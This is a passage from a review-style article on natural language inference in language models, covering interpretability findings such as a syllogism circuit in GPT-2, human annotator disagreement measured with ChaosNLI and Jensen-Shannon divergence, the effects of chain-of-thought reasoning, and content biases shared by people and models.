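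Rodriguez and colleagues then used the 2023 method to find the part of a vector that determines the answer. They expected that copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids would change the answer from "no" to "yes". They trained the method on a balanced mix of questions. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind, and on questions where category and similarity conflict. The table shows how often copying had the predicted effect at the best location, where guessing would give 50%:

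| Model | Correct without copying | Copying, balanced questions | Copying, conflicting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral, 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

On the balanced questions, the copied part accounts for the answers about as well as one could hope, since the models were right no more often. The drop on the conflicting questions suggests that this part mixes category with similarity. The size of the drop depends on the similarity measure, and it was only three to five points with one based on the meanings of words in text.

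These models therefore have something like a rule about categories, but resemblance also affects their answers. They should make most of their mistakes on unusual members of a category and on non-members that resemble its members, both of which are rare in ordinary test sets.

### A circuit for syllogisms

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out a task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and no NLI training. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and 67% of the time it gave "C" a higher probability than "B", which they counted as a correct answer.

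Kim and colleagues studied attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some early heads raise the probability of "B", because the text has already continued "All A are" with "B". Other heads detect that "B" occurs twice. A head in the middle of the network then lowers the probability of the repeated letter, and later heads carry "C" to the end of the text. Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled these heads, but recovered fully when they disabled all the others instead.

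Kim and colleagues also replaced the letters with words. When the premises were true, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", the same heads were still enough to restore much of the performance. When the premises were false, such as "All people are blond", those heads were necessary but not sufficient, because other heads that seem to carry knowledge of the world also affected the answer. Kim and colleagues then changed only the subject, which should make no difference to the logic. The change had little effect with letters but a considerable effect with words. This is similar to the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found in much larger models, but observed inside the network.

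Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern of attention heads. It was right on 100% of the arguments with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false premises. Qwen2.5 also suppressed the repeated term, but at a different position. GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on arguments used almost the same heads as the original, so the mechanism probably comes from pretraining.

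A model that avoids the repeated term and picks the remaining one will complete this syllogism correctly without checking whether the conclusion follows, so pretraining has produced something less than a rule of logic here. All the test arguments were valid, so the experiment could not show whether the circuit would also complete an invalid one, such as "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are". Kim and colleagues say that the mechanism differs from how a trained person applies rules of inference. GPT-2 Medium scored 60% or more on only four of 15 valid forms of syllogism, and 4% on the worst.

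### The assumptions behind causal claims

Matching a network to an algorithm requires translating between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. This is similar to the problem with overly powerful probes, because a complicated enough translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

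Most studies avoid this result by allowing only linear translations, such as rotating a vector's coordinates, which assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. The assumption is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it always holds.

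The objection applies less to the MoNLI and MQNLI experiments, which copied whole vectors and learned no translation. Rodriguez and colleagues did learn one, so they included a control like Hewitt and Liang's, replacing "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". Copying worked less well in the control, which suggests that the method had not simply created the effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that researchers often describe their results in stronger causal terms than the evidence supports. For example, disabling a circuit shows that it affects the answers on the tested prompts, but other circuits might explain the same answers equally well. Lee and colleagues add that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. They still hope that better methods could find shortcuts in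 NLI models without hand-made challenge sets.

In the MoNLI study, Geiger and colleagues picked out the 98 items because BERT behaved as predicted on them, so the same items can't independently test the prediction. A stronger test would fix the location and the kinds of words in advance, then predict the effect of copying internal vectors for new sentences. Only the developers of the leading closed models could run this test on them, because nobody else has access to those models' internal vectors.

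## Comparison with human judgements

A model's accuracy depends on which answers count as correct. In the SNLI and MNLI test sets, the official label is the one that at least three of five people chose, but a larger group sometimes favors a different one.

### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether people's disagreements about inference are just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and the second RTE challenge. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers rated each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

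If people disagree only because some are careless or unsure, their ratings should form a single bell curve around the right answer, and more ratings would locate its centre more precisely. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted the rest twice, once with a single curve and once with as many as the ratings seemed to need. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a sizeable second group of ratings, and the extra curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. For example, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

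Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a smaller experiment, they saw two related words alone, then in sentences, then with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words alone to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory because longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase.

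Seeing the picture a caption describes doesn't reliably make people agree. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge each of 225 SNLI hypotheses against the caption and later against the photograph. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 hypotheses and rose for 85. People were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On captions that split them three to two, their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6, compared with 5.39 when all five agreed.

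The largest collection of repeated labels is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one pair, the premise is "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The official label is "entailment", but the 100 new annotators split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral".

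The larger group sometimes clearly disagreed with the smaller one. SNLI's official label is entailment for the inference that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of 100 people called it neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabelled MNLI pairs. Even if no other labels changed, these changes would affect 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. A model that always gave the larger group's majority answer would therefore score only about 95 or 96% against the official labels, not far above the best fine-tuned models.

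ChaosNLI overstates how often people disagree, because it contains only pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In a pilot, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy, a measure of how spread out the labels are, was 0.31, equivalent to a split of about 94–6 between two labels. For ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs it was 0.80, equivalent to about 76–24. Some of the disagreement is also annotator error. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes a later project, VariErr, that used two rounds of checking to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion on 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs.

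### How close models come to the spread of human answers

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, by comparing each with their average. If p is the distribution of human labels, q the model's probabilities and m = (p + q)/2, then

JSD = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where KL(p, m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

Strictly, the square root makes this the Jensen-Shannon distance. A JSD of 0 means the two distributions are identical. For the parachute pair, a model that gave "entailment" 60% and "neutral" 40% would have a JSD of 0.07 from the human labels. A model that gave them 90% and 10% would have a JSD of 0.32, and one certain of "entailment" would have a JSD of 0.46.

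Nie, Zhou and Bansal had a second group of people label 200 pairs from each part of ChaosNLI, again with 100 labels per pair. The two groups' label distributions differed by 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, were much further from the first group's distribution. The closest differed from it by 0.22 on SNLI. On MNLI, all the models differed from it by about 0.31, slightly more than if they had given each label a probability of one third. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently closer to the human distribution.

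This is unsurprising, since these models learned from pairs with a single official label. If the parachute pair were in the training data, training would reward the model for certainty about "entailment". The result therefore shows that the models' uncertainty doesn't match human disagreement, but it is weak evidence about whether they can find both readings.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which had no such fine-tuning, and found that larger Llama and Mistral models did come closer to the human distribution. The divergence also fell steadily as the team trained two models of its own. All the finished models did better than chance, but even the best was much further from the human distribution than one group of people was from another.

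Human disagreement also helps explain the largest Llama model's MNLI errors, since all 40 that Madaan and colleagues examined were open to interpretation. In one pair, the premise says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. In another, the premise says someone thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that they thought they would like working on Liddy's best. The model was marked wrong for answering "entailment", but 66 of 100 people gave the same answer.

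However, "open to interpretation" is a loose standard, and Madaan and colleagues did not apply it to a matching sample of the model's correct answers. Some of these are disputed too. For a pair about whether "Sorry but that's how it is" contains an apology, the model was marked right for answering "contradiction", although more people chose "entailment" (48) than "contradiction" (40).

Correcting the labels removed only some of the errors. On ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs, the largest Llama model scored 64.0% against the official labels and 69.7% against the new majority. The second group of people's majority vote matched the first group's 86% of the time. Matching that figure is demanding because a group's majority vote is steadier than one person's judgement. If people split 69 to 31 on a pair, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority only 69% of the time. The model may therefore be about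 as good as an individual on these pairs, but nobody has shown that it makes the same errors an individual would.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning in writing could help a model notice a second reading, or it could lead the model to settle on one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. The table gives four of them, before and after reasoning:

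| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI divergence | SNLI accuracy | SNLI divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | 68.8 → 64.4 | 0.093 → 0.080 | 66.8 → 77.8 | 0.144 → 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70B | 66.6 → 68.9 | 0.082 → 0.077 | 61.5 → 75.0 | 0.133 → 0.123 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 43.7 → 67.2 | 0.095 → 0.077 | 59.6 → 77.2 | 0.145 → 0.119 |
| Seed-OSS, 36B | 70.5 → 61.4 | 0.077 → 0.083 | 76.6 → 77.7 | 0.124 → 0.127 |

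Reasoning brought six of the seven models closer to the human distribution on both datasets, even when it lowered their accuracy. But these divergences are not comparable with the 2020 figures, and they don't show the models had reached human level. Chen and colleagues divided the model's raw score for each label by the sum of the three scores. With raw scores of 20, 16 and 14, this gives 40%, 32% and 28%, whereas the usual conversion (softmax) would give the first label 98%. Their method spreads any model's probability more evenly across the labels, which lowers its divergence on pairs people disagree on.

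They also gave each model the reasoning text written by the others. On MNLI, the choice of text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, so the text mostly determined the final answer. The choice of model accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence, though this may partly reflect differences in the scale of the models' raw scores. A measure that uses only the order of the three labels avoids this problem. The choice of model still accounted for 71% of the variation in that measure, so the ranking of the labels depended more on the model than on the text.

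Models' written reasoning contains some information about what people might choose. *Threading the Needle* (2025) used statements from this reasoning to predict human choices on VariErr and two question-answering datasets. Statements in favour of an answer predicted these choices better than statements against it.

On tasks other than NLI, training models to reason seems to make them worse at predicting disagreement between people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason on problems with a single correct answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models judged hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models were closer than the chat models to the distribution of human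 answers in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step brought them closer to it in 70%. People's values affect their answers on these tasks more than on NLI, so the result may not apply to NLI.

Recent small models also don't reliably identify the NLI pairs that people disagree on. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters that accept both text and images. With captions as premises, the best model scored 91.4%, but always answering "neutral" could have scored around 85%. The models' divergence from the human labels ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, though this estimate is rough because each pair had only five labels. The median correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.235.

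Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that NLI models should be scored against the full distribution of human answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, added NLI as a task and scored entries this way.

### Believable conclusions that do not follow

People also let their beliefs influence their judgments of logic. In an earlier psychology experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared this tendency in people and five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so the models could not have seen them before.

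In the NLI task, participants completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. The correct answer, "smaller", follows from the premise but is false in the real world. In the syllogism task, they judged whether arguments were valid. Most people see that "All students read" and "Some people who read are professors" do not imply that some students are professors. They are more likely to be fooled by an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students write essays.

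In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the answer is D and 7. People often choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

| Task | Effect of content on people's accuracy | Effect on the models' accuracy |
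|---|---|---|
| NLI with comparisons of size | none detected | none detected in any model |
| Syllogisms | large | large in all five |
| Wason selection task | clear | clear in three, borderline in two |

Problems that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, on both NLI and syllogisms. On the Wason task, the models were generally more accurate than people but also more affected by the content.

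These results count against part of the memory explanation. A model that accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable may still be able to reason, since people who can reason make the same mistake. But the match between people and models is weakest on NLI itself, where content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either. On the short sentence pairs of McKenna and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-3.5 was about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when it judged the hypothesis to be true.

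The two NLI tests differ in ways that could explain this. Lampinen and colleagues offered two answers, exactly one of which followed, so a participant only had to reverse a comparison. McKenna and colleagues used random premises, which almost never entailed the hypothesis, and the model had to recognise that. Researchers would have to give people the same random premises to find out whether this attestation bias is human-like. The bias is also not inevitable in models, since four of the recent models that Poddar and colleagues tested showed almost no belief effect on syllogisms.

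### What makes a comparison fair

A person who fails a reasoning test may have misread the instructions or lost concentration, and psychologists don't usually conclude that the person lacks the ability. Some researchers want the same caution applied to models. Lappin describes an example from grammar. A 2022 study found that GPT-2 and RoBERTa did worse than chance at matching verbs to subjects in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", while people generally did better. In 2024 Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. With two example sentences in the prompt, the smaller of two Chinchilla models did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better on almost every construction. But Chinchilla is also a stronger model than GPT-2, so the prompt may not explain the whole improvement.

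The people who provided human scores on NLI were prepared for the task too. About 40% of the workers who applied to label ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI pairs failed a test of five easy examples. Those who passed practised on 10 to 12 more, with corrections, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on check questions fell below 75%. The people tested on HANS had also passed control questions. This is much more preparation than a model gets when prompted without a solved example, but far less than it gets from fine-tuning on MNLI.

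If every wrong answer can be blamed on a poor prompt or a debatable label, no experiment can show that a model lacks an ability. This defence is therefore useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who blames the prompt should say beforehand which change will help, and check that the same change doesn't also improve the score of a model that lacks the ability. The results of Madaan and colleagues partly meet this standard. Adding one solved example to the prompt greatly improved the released models' scores, but their own 8-billion-parameter model stayed at chance on MNLI even with four, so the examples alone don't produce the right answers.

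Counting how many of a model's errors are answers that almost nobody gives would test the ambiguity defence by separating reasonable disagreement from failures of inference. "Neutral" is a defensible answer to the Cuba pair because 31 of 100 people chose it, but "contradiction" would not be defensible for the Liddy pair, where only 2 people chose it.

Ni and colleagues found that asking a model what share of people would give an answer nearly always produced a better estimate of that share than repeatedly sampling the model's own answers. On the items that divided people most, asking directly was better in 98% of comparisons. A model can therefore predict that people will disagree even when its own answers don't reflect that disagreement.

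Lappin concludes that models are still "at a significant distance from human performance" on inference across different domains. He bases his direct comparison with people on a 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science journals, in which experts had an F1 of 89.3, non-experts 79.8 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 77.2. The other models were BERT, SciBERT, XLNet, Llama-2 and Mistral, so his evidence includes none of the stronger models of 2025 and 2026. The RoBERTa results only partly support his conclusion. The model was less than three points behind the non-experts, and its score fell by only about two points when it was tested on a branch of computer science it had not been trained on. The experts' larger lead may come from their knowledge of computer science as much as from better inference.
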